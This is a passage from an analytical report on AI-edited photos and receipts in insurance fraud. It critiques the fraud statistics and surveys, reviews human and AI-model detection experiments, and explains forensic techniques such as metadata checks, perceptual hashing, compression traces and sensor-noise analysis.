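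"Tripled" is also the wrong arithmetic. Ten cases that increase by 300% become 40, whereas ten cases that triple become 30.

The number appeared again in January 2026, in a Forbes article that the National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), an American anti-fraud body funded by insurers, reposted on its website. In *How Insurers Are Responding to The Rise of GenAI-Fueled Auto Insurance Fraud*, Hever (2026) wrote that a major British insurer had noted a 300% increase in doctored claim photos "in just one year". Hever attributed the increase to generative AI and named neither the insurer nor the year, so a reader in 2026 would naturally assume the figure was recent.

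### The estimate credited to Gen Re

An American figure is even more poorly sourced. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Gen AI Fuels Insurance Fraud Arms Race*, the reinsurer Gen Re (a company that insures other insurers) estimated that "AI-enhanced" insurance fraud cases in the United States rose from fewer than 20,000 in 2022 to more than 80,000 in 2025. The article gives no method or definition for the estimate and does not name its source document.

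Gen Re published an analysis of AI and fraud, written with the NICB, in April 2026. *Generative AI rewrites the playbook on insurance fraud* (Araullo, 2026) describes the analysis but does not include the estimate. Its only figure of 20,000 is the number of fake identity documents that criminals can produce at one time. No method for the estimate appears to be public.

The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what was counted and how. "AI-enhanced" could mean a wholly generated photograph of a crash or a letter that a chatbot helped to write. The cases could be proven frauds, suspicions, or a projection from a small sample. Few insurers were looking for AI-made evidence in 2022, so even a careful count of known cases would have been too low at first and then risen quickly as insurers began to look.

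Many of the same articles also cite $308.6 billion a year as the cost of insurance fraud in the United States. The Coalition Against Insurance Fraud published that estimate in 2022, so it cannot include the effects of today's image editors. Insurance Thought Leadership puts the share for property and casualty insurance, which covers cars and homes, at about $45 billion. Araullo adds a Deloitte forecast that American fraud losses tied to generative AI will grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027, but this forecast isn't limited to insurance.

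### Verisk's survey of consumers

Verisk, an American data company that sells anti-fraud software to insurers, commissioned the most detailed survey, the *State of Insurance Fraud Study* (2026). It covers 1,000 American adults who own a smartphone, computer or tablet, and 300 American claims professionals. Both groups answered between December 2025 and January 2026.

More than a third of the consumers (36%) thought it at least somewhat likely that they would break an insurer's rules by making a small edit that helped their claim. The share was 55% among Gen Z, the youngest group, 49% among millennials, 28% among Gen X and 12% among baby boomers. Verisk also asked which actions were acceptable:

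| Action | Share who accept it |
|---|---:|
| Adjusting brightness, clarity or contrast to show damage better | 52% |
| Flipping or rotating an image | 41% |
| Repairing a blurry or damaged photo so that damage is visible | 41% |
| Cropping out unrelated background | 39% |
| Exaggerating damage | 15% |
| Creating a photo of damage that never happened | 13% |
| Removing the image's metadata | 13% |
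| Editing the metadata | 13% |
| Altering the amount on an invoice or receipt | 11% |
| None of these | 20% |

Metadata is information stored with a picture, such as the time and place where somebody took it.

The 36% is a poor measure of dishonesty because it counts people who would brighten a dark photograph against the rules along with people who would enlarge a dent. Only 15% approved of exaggerating damage, so many of the 36% probably had milder edits in mind, though people sometimes expect to do things they consider wrong. In a separate question, 65% called it unacceptable to make damage look worse.

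The 13% figure for accepting a photo of invented damage is more alarming, but it may be too high. The same share accepted removing metadata, which can be innocent, and the five least popular actions all scored between 11% and 15%, perhaps because some respondents ticked boxes carelessly. If 5% did so, that would account for much of the 13%. And people who call something acceptable in a questionnaire may never make a false claim.

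In Verisk's survey, 57% of consumers said they had used AI editing tools, and 41% said they knew someone who had used them to alter or create a photo, video or document for financial gain. That includes returning goods and selling things online as well as insurance. Many people can also know the same offender. If everyone knew the relevant habits of 100 randomly chosen people, 41% would know an offender even if only about one person in 190 was one.

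In a Verisk survey, 62% of consumers said people use AI to manipulate documents for insurance claims "often" or "very often". Verisk defined "very often" as more than 50% of the time, and 29% of consumers chose it. If that 29% were right, most claim documents would be fake. Hardly any of the consumers could have known the actual rate, so their answers probably reflect the news they had seen more than how often such fraud occurs.

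Most respondents expected that an insurer who found an altered photo would take legal action (60%) or deny the claim (57%). Only 21% thought insurers were very likely to spot an edit to a real photo or video. The most common worry was higher premiums for honest customers (42%), while 36% worried that an insurer would wrongly flag a legitimate claim and refuse to pay it.

### Verisk's survey of claims professionals

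The professionals were managers or more senior staff at property and casualty insurers, life insurers, reinsurers and firms that administer claims for others, so some of them rarely handle photographs of damaged cars. Verisk calls them "insurers" in its results, but they are individuals, and several may work for the same company.

Among respondents, 99% had come across manipulated or AI-altered documentation, and 98% agreed that AI editing tools were driving a rise in fraud with digital media. 76% thought that submissions had become more sophisticated in the past year.

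Very different rates of fraud could produce the 99% figure, so it does not show how common such fraud is. Suppose one claim in 1,000 contains a manipulated document, and a manager's team handles 5,000 claims. If the team recognises every fake, the chance that it sees at least one is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If one claim in 100 contained a fake, the chance would be practically 100%. The wording also covers any manipulated document, including conventional invoices with altered totals.

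The professionals were less sure of their ability to recognise fakes. While 58% were very confident that they could detect edits to real photos or videos, only 32% were very confident about deepfakes. Asked about judging digital media at scale, 43% were very confident and 55% somewhat confident. Yet 66% believed that fraud of this kind often or very often goes undetected. These last two results are hard to reconcile unless many respondents trust their own teams but doubt others. The 66% figure is an informed guess, because nobody can count the fakes they have missed.

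Fifty-three percent of the professionals believed that at least half of the policyholders who alter photos or documents do not realise it may be fraud. If they are right, many altered images come from people who think they are helping the claims handler see the damage.

### Admiral's and SAS's surveys

In Admiral's survey, 13% of respondents admitted to having inflated an insurance claim, 25% had felt tempted to, and 27% did not know what counts as insurance fraud. The 13% figure is better evidence of behaviour than Verisk's 36% because it concerns what people say they have done. But it covers any exaggeration, such as adding a camera to a list of stolen goods, and Admiral does not say how many of these people had edited a picture.

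The share of people who have inflated a claim is also different from the share of claims that are inflated. If everyone makes five claims in a lifetime and one person in eight inflates one of them, 2.5% of claims are inflated. The true figure could be higher, since some people will not admit to fraud even in a survey and others inflate every claim they make. Admiral's 13% only coincidentally matches the share of Verisk's respondents who would accept a photo of invented damage, as the two surveys were in different countries and asked different questions.

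The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and the software vendor SAS surveyed anti-fraud professionals. SAS's *Insurers grapple with new fraud threat* reports that only 7% considered their organisation more than moderately prepared to detect or prevent fraud that uses AI. Among those who worked in insurance, none expressed more than moderate confidence. The article does not give the number of respondents, and the insurance result means little if only a handful worked in insurance.

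A third of Verisk's professionals were very confident of spotting deepfakes, while none of SAS's insurance respondents went above "moderate", but the two results are not directly comparable. SAS and the ACFE asked fraud specialists about AI-driven fraud in general, which includes cloned voices and invented identities, while Verisk surveyed people who manage claims. Neither survey tested whether respondents could tell fake images from real ones. A confident claims manager can still be wrong, so these answers cannot replace such a test.

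Another survey, which MoneySuperMarket cites, was published in 2024 by Sprout.AI, a supplier of claims software. It found that 65% of British claims handlers had seen an increase in fraudulent claims since 2021. Their recollection may be accurate, but they may also have learned to look for fraud during those three years.

### What sellers of detection tools stand to gain

Verisk, SAS and Sprout.AI all sell software to insurers, and Allianz published its 300% figure in a joint announcement with a supplier. Findings that fraud is growing and insurers feel unprepared help such companies sell their products. This affects which questions they ask and which results they put in the headline, though it is no reason to think they invented the answers.

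Verisk's press release for its study, *AI editing tools are fueling a new era of insurance fraud*, reports consumers' belief that manipulation is common, then introduces the professionals' answers as the same trend happening in real time. This makes the beliefs of people who mostly never see a claim file appear to confirm what claims managers report. The full study concludes that digital manipulation is "no longer a fringe behavior", although Verisk had not measured how many claims contain it. SAS describes its detection product in the same article as its survey and mentions a customer who had asked for help with a surge in fraudulent receipts, but does not say how many receipts were involved.

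Verisk also asked professionals about their difficulties. Of those surveyed, 38% said that detection tools miss too many fraudulent submissions, and 35% said that the tools produce too many false alarms. These results deserve more weight than the headline numbers, because Verisk sells such tools and has little reason to exaggerate their faults.

Insurers have reasons besides deterrence to publicize the fraud they detect. They can use a large total to show shareholders that they are vigilant. Aviva presented its half-year figure as a sign of its commitment to protecting customers. An insurer would have much less reason to publicize an estimate of the fraud it had missed and paid for.

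### A random audit of paid claims

An insurer could measure the true rate by investigating a random sample of the claims it has paid. It would list every paid claim from, say, the past month that relied on an uploaded picture or document, then choose 2,000 at random, regardless of their value or fraud score. Investigators usually look at claims that already seem odd, but this audit has to find fakes that seemed normal. The claims have to be recent because drivers repair their cars and the evidence disappears.

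Investigators would check all 2,000 claims with the same care. They could inspect the car, ask the garage whether it issued the invoice, search old claims and the internet for the same picture, and request the original file from the claimant's phone. If they relied on a detector alone, they would count its mistakes as fraud and miss every reused image. They would then sort the claims by kind of false evidence, with separate categories for harmless edits and for pictures altered with an unknown tool.

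Some claims would stay unresolved, and the insurer should report them separately. If investigators proved that 20 of the 2,000 claims contained false evidence and could not decide about another 60, the rate in the sample would be between 1% and 4%.

Chance adds further uncertainty. With 20 proven fakes and no unresolved cases, the estimate would be 1%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 1.5%. If investigators found no fakes, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%. An insurer most worried about claims approved by software alone could sample more of them and give each one less weight in the overall estimate.

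The investigators would make mistakes too. To measure how often, the insurer could add 50 fake claims and some claims it knew to be genuine, without telling the investigators which they were. If the investigators caught 40 of the 50 fakes, they would be missing about a fifth of such cases, and an observed rate of 1% would suggest a true rate of about 1.25%. The genuine claims would show how often the investigators accused honest people. That check matters most when fraud is rare, because a few wrong accusations could then make up much of the apparent fraud.

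To estimate the total number of fakes, the insurer would add those it had already rejected to those among the paid claims. Suppose it receives 100,000 claims in a year, rejects 500 for false evidence and pays the other 99,500. The audit finds a rate of 1% among the paid claims, or 995 fakes. The total is about 1,495 fakes, or 1.5% of all claims, and the insurer caught a third of them.

Repeating the audit would help to separate more fraud from better detection. Suppose that in the next year the insurer rejects 900 claims, and the rate among the paid ones falls to 0.6%, or about 595 fakes. The total is again about 1,495. A press release could truthfully announce an 80% rise in detected fraud in a year when the amount of fraud had not changed. (With 2,000 audited claims a year, the fall from 1% to 0.6% could easily be chance, so the insurer would need a larger sample to be sure.)

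At £80 a visit, the invented price from the earlier example, inspecting 2,000 cars would cost £160,000, excluding the cost of telephoning garages. The audit would also annoy honest customers who thought their claims were finished. No insurer seems to have published such an audit. In Verisk's survey, 48% of the professionals said their companies had carried out internal audits or assessments of digital media fraud in the past year, but Verisk did not publish the findings or say whether any had used a random sample.

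## Experiments on human detection

Most of the claims professionals in Verisk's survey were very confident that they could spot edits to real photographs, but the experiments published so far offer little support for that confidence.

### Milliman's car damage quiz

The test closest to motor claims comes from Milliman, an actuarial consultancy that advises insurers. *Accidents that never happened* (Gaweda, van Es and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were only 50% accurate at recognising AI-manipulated photos of car damage, and that even experienced professionals did no better than chance.

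Niels van der Laan, a partner at Milliman, gave more detail in an interview with the Dutch Association of Insurers. Each participant looked at 20 pictures of damage such as flat tyres, hail dents, and broken bumpers and mirrors, and marked each one as real or fake. The average score was 46%. Neither age nor experience with AI and fraud detection made a significant difference.

Neither the interview nor Milliman's summary gives the number of participants, their occupations, the image generator or the share of fakes. They also don't explain why one figure is 50% and the other 46%. These gaps limit what readers can conclude from the headline. Someone who guesses on 20 pictures will often score 40% or 60%, so an average of 46% from ten people could easily be luck. The same average from a hundred people would be harder to attribute to luck, though a few very good fakes can lower everyone's scores.

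The finding about professionals depends even more on the number of participants. If 15 fraud specialists and 15 other people took the quiz, a true 8-point advantage for the specialists would not be statistically significant about half the time. "No significant difference" could therefore mean that experience doesn't help, or that too few experienced people took part.

Milliman also tried off-the-shelf detection tools and describes the results as mixed, but its summary gives no scores. Checking metadata sometimes helped but was easy to get around, and advanced forensic tools often performed poorly. Many online tools required users to upload sensitive customer data. Van der Laan mentioned a photo of a broken side mirror in which a reflection showed the mirror intact, an inconsistency that a person can notice fairly easily but software may miss.

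### Three ways to score 50%

People can score 50% by behaving in very different ways. This table compares a test in which half the pictures are fake with a hypothetical claims desk that receives 1,000 pictures, 10 of them fake.

| What the person does | Accuracy in the test | Fakes caught at the desk | Honest claimants flagged | Accuracy at the desk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Passes every picture | 50% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% |
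| Tosses a coin | 50% | 5 of 10 | 495 of 990 | 50% |
| Flags every picture | 50% | 10 of 10 | 990 of 990 | 1% |

The first person misses every fake, which costs the insurer money, and the third accuses every customer of submitting one. Milliman's headline figure is consistent with all three people because it does not separate missed fakes from false alarms.

### Generated photographs of ordinary losses

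*Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) does report the two kinds of error separately. The researchers collected 200 real photographs of the sort people submit in small disputes, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts. An AI model described each photograph in words, and six image generators turned each description into a new picture. The fakes were therefore wholly generated, unlike Milliman's, which were manipulated photos. The 136 participants, none recruited for forensic training, each judged 10 real and 10 generated pictures.

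Participants were right 64.8% of the time. They missed 34.6% of the fakes and flagged 35.8% of the real photographs. For car damage, they caught 72% of the fakes and flagged 38% of the real photographs. At those rates, the invented claims desk would catch about 7 of the 10 fakes and put 376 honest claimants under suspicion.

Even the 72% figure overstates how well people detect the harder fakes, because it averages over easy and hard generators. Across all kinds of evidence, participants flagged 93% of the pictures from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus but only 62% of those from Google's original Nano Banana model, and 48.5% of those from its later Gemini 3 Pro Image. Participants still had some ability to detect the Gemini 3 Pro Image pictures, though too little to settle a claim. They flagged only 35.8% of real photographs, whereas a person with no ability would flag fakes and real photographs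 equally often. Tan and colleagues are therefore slightly too pessimistic in calling the 48.5% result indistinguishable from chance.

The fastest fifth of judgements took about 12 seconds and were 72% correct, while the slowest fifth took about two minutes and were 61% correct, presumably because people spent longer on pictures they could not work out. Confidence was a better guide to accuracy than time spent. When participants gave the highest confidence rating, they were right 82% of the time.

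### The general public

The largest of these experiments is an online quiz run by Microsoft, in which more than 12,500 people around the world made about 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, 2025). According to TechSpot, the most deceptive pictures included real photographs into which AI had inserted something, which is how a fraudster would add a dent to a car. PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) reported that the Microsoft team thought its result probably overstated people's current ability, since generators had improved.

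Other samples of the public have done much better or much worse. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) tested people on faces made by ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. A reanalysis of that experiment, *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), reports that 1,667 participants correctly classified 86% of the real faces and 85% of the fakes. Pavão (2025) deliberately chose difficult cases for *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, and 165 people scored 54%. A researcher can get almost any score by choosing the pictures, so a result like Milliman's means little unless readers can see the pictures used.

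### Generated and edited receipts

*GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested people and software on 935 generated receipts and 300 real ones. The 30 human participants each viewed about 100 receipts, typically for 14 seconds each, and rated how realistic each receipt looked from 1 to 5. Nobody asked them whether a receipt was fake, but the researchers later counted any score of 3 or lower as a verdict of "fake". The researchers also asked five general-purpose AI models for a direct verdict.

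| Judge | Generated receipts flagged | Real receipts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| People (score of 3 or lower) | 77.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 53.0% | 5.7% |
| Grok 4 | 99.9% | 90.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 11.4% | 1.7% |

People's results depend heavily on the cutoff for "fake". If only scores of 1 and 2 count, people caught 48.5% of the generated receipts and flagged 6% of the real ones. If scores up to 4 count, they caught 93.1% and flagged 30.7%.

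Zhang and colleagues attribute the best models' lead to arithmetic. The image generator draws plausible digits without calculating, so the prices often fail to add up to the total. Claude noted that the sum was wrong on 97% of the generated receipts. But when the researchers discounted receipts that a model had flagged for arithmetic alone, Claude and Gemini kept about 94% of their overall score, so the models must also have been using other clues, such as implausible addresses.

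The comparison is also unfair to people, because participants were told to judge only appearance, while a claims handler can use a calculator. All the fakes came from one generator, while the real receipts came from existing public collections and were in a different file format. These differences in source and format may have made the task easier for both people and software.

Participants in Tan and colleagues' experiment had far more trouble with real receipts, flagging 51% of them. They knew that some pictures were fake and had to choose between "real", "synthetic" and "unsure". They wrote that they rejected genuine receipts because of creases, warped paper and uneven text, all of which are normal on a till receipt carried in a pocket.

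Edited receipts may be even harder to recognise than generated ones. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a study in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 to replace small areas of documents, such as a date or a total. People were right 50.1% of the time.

Scam AI, which develops software for detecting document fraud, lists the GPT4o-Receipt collection among its own datasets, along with 3,066 documents edited with GPT-Image-2 that appear to be the ones in the ChannelNews story. The company benefits from evidence that people cannot detect such fraud unaided, but it has less to gain from the finding that anyone can use a general-purpose chatbot to check receipts.

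### Loan processors and underwriters

Three researchers who worked on GPT4o-Receipt also ran a small test of professionals, reported in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). They started with 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms from one consenting person. AI agents replaced the name, address and account numbers, but not the amounts or dates, to create 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants.

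Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's files for $25 or $30. They knew they were part of a research study, but not that the documents had been altered. They returned 132 judgements, rating files as clear in 115, suspicious in 15 and lacking enough information in 2. The researchers then checked each concern against the original document. Only 14 judgements (10.6%) included a concern caused by an edit.

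All 14 detections involved numbers that did not match. The editing software had introduced these mismatches by accident, and the researchers knowingly left them in. Reviewers noticed 9 of the 23 cases in which a file contradicted itself, but only 5 of the 78 in which it contradicted another file. They found nothing in the 31 files without a mismatch. Some of their complaints were about appearance, such as transactions that looked cropped, but the genuine statements looked the same.

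This is weak evidence about the profession, since three people reviewed three different sets of files. The test included no genuine files, so it cannot show how often such reviewers would accuse an honest applicant. One reviewer also reported a labelling mistake after submitting the results and changed 18 files from "suspicious" to "clear". According to the ethics statement, the authors work for Scam AI, though a first-page note describes some of them as independent researchers. The pattern in the successes is more useful than the 10.6%, because it matches the insurance cases in which a contradiction exposed the fraud.

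### Differences from a claims desk

Ren and colleagues, unusually, did not tell their reviewers to expect fakes. Participants in a quiz are told to look for fakes, and many will assume that about half the pictures are fake. A claims handler who sees mostly honest claims has less reason to look closely and will probably flag fewer pictures, both real and fake. The detection rate and the false alarm rate are therefore both likely to differ between a quiz and real claims handling.

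Claims handlers also have more information than quiz participants. They may have the policy, earlier claims, a repair estimate and several photographs of the same car, and they can phone the garage. Tan and colleagues showed participants one picture at a time, with no case file and no way to zoom in. Some participants still drew on everyday knowledge. One rejected a generated picture of burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would serve them together. All four AI models in the experiment classified the picture as real.

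Being less suspicious than participants in these experiments should make claims handlers miss more fakes, but having more information should help them detect fakes. No published experiment seems to have tested working claims handlers on complete claim files with a realistic share of fakes.

### Training and lists of clues

Practice alone seems to do little to improve detection. Tan and colleagues' participants scored 63% on their first five pictures and 64% on their last five, and Pavão also found limited improvement over repeated attempts. However, neither experiment included instruction.

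*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested a 30-minute lesson on 32 US government intelligence analysts. An expert showed them 50 generated images and 7 real ones, and pointed out faults such as malformed hands, waxy textures and inconsistent shadows. Each analyst judged one set of 40 images before the lesson and a different set of 40 afterwards, and two groups saw the sets in opposite orders.

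Kamali and colleagues report that the lesson raised accuracy by 9 percentage points from 72%, mainly because analysts flagged fewer real images. But their table implies a smaller gain. Trained analysts scored 78% on set A and 73% on set B, compared with 72% and 68% for untrained analysts, an average gain of about 5.5 points. The reported 9 points is the difference between the two groups' improvements (10 points and 1 point), which is mostly due to set A being easier.

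The same calculation also changes the second finding. Scores rose by about 8 points on generated images and 3 points on real ones, and the smaller gain could easily be chance. The lesson probably helped, mainly by making analysts better at catching fakes. They took the second test straight after the lesson, so the experiment cannot show how long the benefit lasted. The pictures were also of people, and advice about hands and skin is of little use in judging a photograph of a dented door.

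Kamali and colleagues also review earlier experiments, which mostly used portraits. In one, by Chen and colleagues, training improved accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but reduced it on real faces by 5. That is a clear improvement on a test with equal numbers of each. At the invented claims desk, where 10 of 1,000 pictures are fake, the same changes would mean catching about 2 more fakes and flagging about 50 more honest claimants.

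The effect of training depends on its format. Bray and colleagues found that a written checklist without pictures brought no significant improvement. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) compared several formats and found that simple descriptions of clues alongside example images worked best. Ten practice questions with feedback worked less well, perhaps because ten were too few.

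Insurers can find lists of clues for spotting fake photographs, but not evidence that the lists work. In *Can you spot the fake?*, Araullo reports advice from SAS to look for misplaced shadows, damage that does not fit the impact, blurred number plates and unusually empty backgrounds. SAS illustrated the advice with three pictures but did not test whether it helped anyone. Damage that does not fit the impact is worth checking in any claim, but a plate may be blurred only because the driver's hand shook or the driver wanted privacy.

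Tan and colleagues suggest teaching people to recognize the ordinary flaws of real photographs, so that they stop mistaking a creased receipt for a forgery. They did not test this. Kamali and colleagues had included real images with compression and focus faults in their lesson for the same reason, but the lesson had only 7 real examples and 50 generated ones, so it was a weak test of the idea.

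## How forensic software examines an image

Forensic software checks for physical and statistical regularities that an ordinary photograph has and an altered one may lack. Suppose a driver photographs an undamaged silver hatchback at home on Tuesday evening, uses an AI editor to add a dent to the rear door, and uploads the result through the insurer's web form, claiming that another car hit the door in a supermarket car park on Saturday. Everything in the photograph except the dent is real.

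SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025), guidance from an American group of forensic practitioners, recommends examining both an image's structure (the file, its compression history and its noise) and its content (the visible scene). It warns that a single still can contain a manipulation that a trained examiner will miss, so it advises examining a series of pictures of the same subject. If an insurer asks for photographs of a dented car door from four angles, a dishonest claimant has to fake the same dent in all four.

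### Metadata

When a phone saves a photograph, it also records the time, its own make and model, the camera settings and often the location. Software reads this data and compares the time and any location with the date and place on the claim form.

In this claim they would fit the story, because people often photograph damage at home a few days later. A date before Saturday would contradict it. Metadata is therefore better at exposing a reused image than an edit, although the file may record which software last saved it. Some files also contain a small preview picture, which may still show the undamaged door.

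Ordinary metadata is not signed, so nothing proves that the camera wrote it. Signed provenance records are meant to solve this problem. SWGDE cautions that metadata can be "limited, absent, or altered", and when it is missing, the reason is often innocent. For example, according to Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over your shared photo location data* (2026), the standard Android screen for choosing photos removes the location by default, and Google is adding an option to keep it.

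iPhones have had a similar problem. Sam W (2023), in *Uploading from camera on iOS unconditionally strips EXIF GPS location data*, a bug report to the makers of Safari's browser engine, described photos losing their location when the user took them during a web upload, but not when the user chose them from the library. If this still happens, an insurer whose web page asks for a fresh photograph, which leaves less opportunity for editing, loses the location by asking.

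Other properties of the file can explain why metadata is missing. Forensic Focus' *How to Identify Social Media Images and Analyze Them with Amped Authenticate* describes a tool that compares a picture's dimensions, compression settings and file name with those typical of WhatsApp, Facebook and other services. If the driver's picture matches WhatsApp's pattern, the app probably removed the metadata.

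### Matching by perceptual hash

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. With a cryptographic hash, changing one pixel changes the whole code, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little if the picture still looks much the same. *MONET* (2026), a paper about a large collection of training pictures for image generators, gives the steps of a common version:

1. Convert the picture to grey and shrink it to 32 × 32 pixels.
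2. Rewrite it as a sum of light-and-dark wave patterns, from broad to fine (a discrete cosine transform).
3. Keep the 64 numbers that describe the broadest patterns.
4. Write 1 for each number above the median of the 64, and 0 for the rest.

The program compares two pictures by counting the positions at which their codes differ. This count is called the Hamming distance. In this invented example, the program compares a photograph from a claim the insurer has already paid with a re-saved copy and with a picture of a different car.

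| Bits | Paid photograph | Re-saved copy | Differences | Different car | Differences |
|---|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| 1–8 | 10110110 | 10110110 | 0 | 01100110 | 3 |
| 9–16 | 01100001 | 01100001 | 0 | 11001001 | 3 |
| 17–24 | 11000101 | 11000100 | 1 | 10010011 | 4 |
| 25–32 | 00111010 | 00111010 | 0 | 01011001 | 4 |
| 33–40 | 01011101 | 01011101 | 0 | 10101010 | 7 |
| 41–48 | 10010110 | 10010111 | 1 | 00110110 | 2 |
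| 49–56 | 01100011 | 01100011 | 0 | 01101010 | 2 |
| 57–64 | 10101000 | 10101000 | 0 | 11000101 | 5 |
| Total | | | 2 | | 30 |

*PIXELMOD* (2024), a study of misleading pictures on Twitter, notes that earlier researchers recommended a threshold of six or eight for this kind of hash. With either threshold, the program would match the re-saved copy and reject the different car.

A small dent barely changes an image's broad patterns, so a hash can match a doctored photograph to the original, which shows no damage. That would work for a picture like the one of the tradesman's van, whose original was on social media, but not for the one of the hatchback, which the driver took on Tuesday and never published.

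Hashes also produce false matches. If every bit were random, the hashes of two unrelated pictures would be within a distance of eight about three times in ten billion comparisons, and a search of 10 million stored photographs would wrongly match about one upload in 360. Hashes of real photographs are more alike than random bits would be. *MONET* shows unrelated pictures of small objects on plain backgrounds at a distance of only 1. Claim photographs with a car in the middle of the frame may well have the same problem, so somebody has to look at both pictures before accusing anyone.

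This hash can also miss copies that have been cropped or flipped. As a second check, *MONET* used a neural network trained to recognise copies, which caught many of the cropped and recoloured duplicates that the hash had missed. But the network also classed two bar charts with different data as near-duplicates because they used the same template. It could make the same mistake with two genuine invoices from one garage.

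An article from the National Insurance Crime Bureau (2025) recommends comparing the text of documents to find, for example, serial numbers that appear twice. It also describes a case Verisk helped investigate, in which an appraiser submitted 170 duplicate photographs over two years. The insurer had paid more than $1 million on the affected claims.

None of these methods is designed to recognise an old dent in a new photograph. A 2018 system by Li and colleagues was an early attempt to do this. They trained a fast object detector on about 1,300 pictures from Google and Bing to find scratches, dents and cracks. A second network turned the damaged patch and the whole car into lists of numbers, and the system ranked past claims by their similarity to the new one. If the score was high, a person would look up the earlier file. The hatchback's dent would have passed even a perfect version of this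 check, since no earlier claim contains it.

### Traces of compression

JPEG, the usual format for photographs, divides a picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rounds off fine detail in each block. Every save leaves a grid and a pattern of rounding. If someone pastes in a patch from another picture, the patch's grid may not line up with the rest of the image, or the patch may show signs of having been saved a different number of times. Software can map where the pattern changes.

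In an example from SWGDE, most of the images showed no such compression, but a large part of one had visible 8 × 8 blocks. The light, scale and focus in that part also did not match the rest, and the analyst concluded that someone had manipulated the image.

In the hatchback photograph, this check could work if the editor changed only the pixels in the patch of door. Resizing or re-saving the finished picture weakens the check, because the new compression affects the door and the driveway alike. A visible break doesn't prove fraud, since covering a neighbour's number plate would also leave one.

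### The sensor's noise pattern

Tiny manufacturing flaws make each point on a camera sensor slightly too sensitive or too insensitive to light. If the true value is 100, one pixel might always record 101 and its neighbour 99. This pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity (PRNU), differs from one sensor to the next.

To measure a phone sensor's noise pattern, software needs other photographs from the same phone. *A New Hope for PRNU on Modern Smartphones?* (Loison, Bammey and colleagues, 2026) used 20 for each phone. The program smooths each picture and subtracts the smoothed version from the original, which leaves the noise. It then cancels out most traces of the individual scenes by combining the noise from all 20 pictures, with more weight given to bright pixels.

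The program extracts the noise from the disputed photograph in the same way and correlates it with the phone's pattern. The score is the squared correlation when the two are correctly aligned, divided by the average squared correlation when one is shifted against the other. A traditional threshold for a match is 60.

A match with the driver's phone would not show whether the dent is real, because the driver took the photograph with that phone. *The Adobe Hidden Feature and its Impact on Sensor Attribution* (2024) notes that the pattern can also reveal manipulation of specific areas. If the editor replaced only part of the door, the phone's pattern should be missing there and present elsewhere. A small or dark patch may contain too little signal to tell. The insurer would also need the driver to hand over the phone or a set of its pictures, which is a lot to ask for a £600 claim.

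Even matching a photo to the phone that took it has become less reliable, because software on recent phones leaves marks that many phones share. *Diagonal Artifacts in Samsung Images* (2025) found diagonal patterns that cause false matches in images from several Galaxy models. *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern* (2025) found that the iPhone's portrait mode adds a pattern that correlates more strongly than the phone's own pattern.

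Loison and colleagues measured the effect on 30 recent phones. For iPhones running one version of Apple's software, they had to raise the threshold from 60 to 1,527 to limit false matches to 5%, and could then match only 11.2% of photographs to the right phone. Subtracting each photograph's average score against other phones of the same model raised this share to 93.8%. The correction is not ready for casework because it assumes that the true phone is among the candidates, and no group in the experiment had more than six phones.

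### Models that mark the altered region

Some neural networks combine several kinds of local evidence, such as compression, noise and unnatural edges. Researchers train them on altered pictures together with maps of the altered areas. The networks then produce similar maps, with the suspicious pixels highlighted. For the hatchback, a good result would highlight only the dent. A map is more useful to a claims handler than a single score because the handler can see whether the suspicious pixels are on the damage or on something that usually doesn't matter, such as the sky.

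These networks can come to rely on features of their training pictures that other edits lack. *TGIF2* (Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on AI edits. Most training and test collections consist of edits that replace whole objects, such as a cat or a pair of skis, so the researchers added edits to randomly placed rectangular areas. Two of the three best networks did worse on these, which suggests that they relied partly on the outlines of objects. A dent lies within an object and has no such outline, so it may be harder for these networks to detect.

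### Edits that regenerate the whole picture

Many AI editors first use an encoder to turn the photograph into a much smaller grid of numbers, often with one position for each 8 × 8 block of pixels. The model changes the numbers for the door, and a decoder draws a complete new picture from the grid. The grid can hold the shape of the car and the texture of the driveway, but it is too small to hold the tiny errors of millions of sensor points, so the new picture lacks most of them.

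The new picture therefore differs slightly from the photograph everywhere, even in areas the driver did not ask to change. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attributed 97% of the change in fine detail outside the edited area to encoding and decoding the image.

Local methods compare parts of a picture with one another, so they need a boundary between pixels with different histories. Some editors preserve that boundary by pasting the new patch back into the original photograph, which Mareen and colleagues call splicing. Adobe's Firefly did this in their tests. If an editor instead delivers the fully regenerated picture, the decoder has produced both the dent and the undamaged bodywork. The original photograph's compression grid and sensor pattern are then weak or missing everywhere, so local methods can't distinguish the dent from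 the rest of the picture. One network had an average score of 0.89 out of 1 for marking spliced edits, but scored 0.02 on regenerated ones.

Two of the networks improved greatly after further training on regenerated pictures, so some local evidence must survive regeneration. But when they were trained on one generator's edits, they did poorly on edits from other generators.

### Detectors that score the whole image

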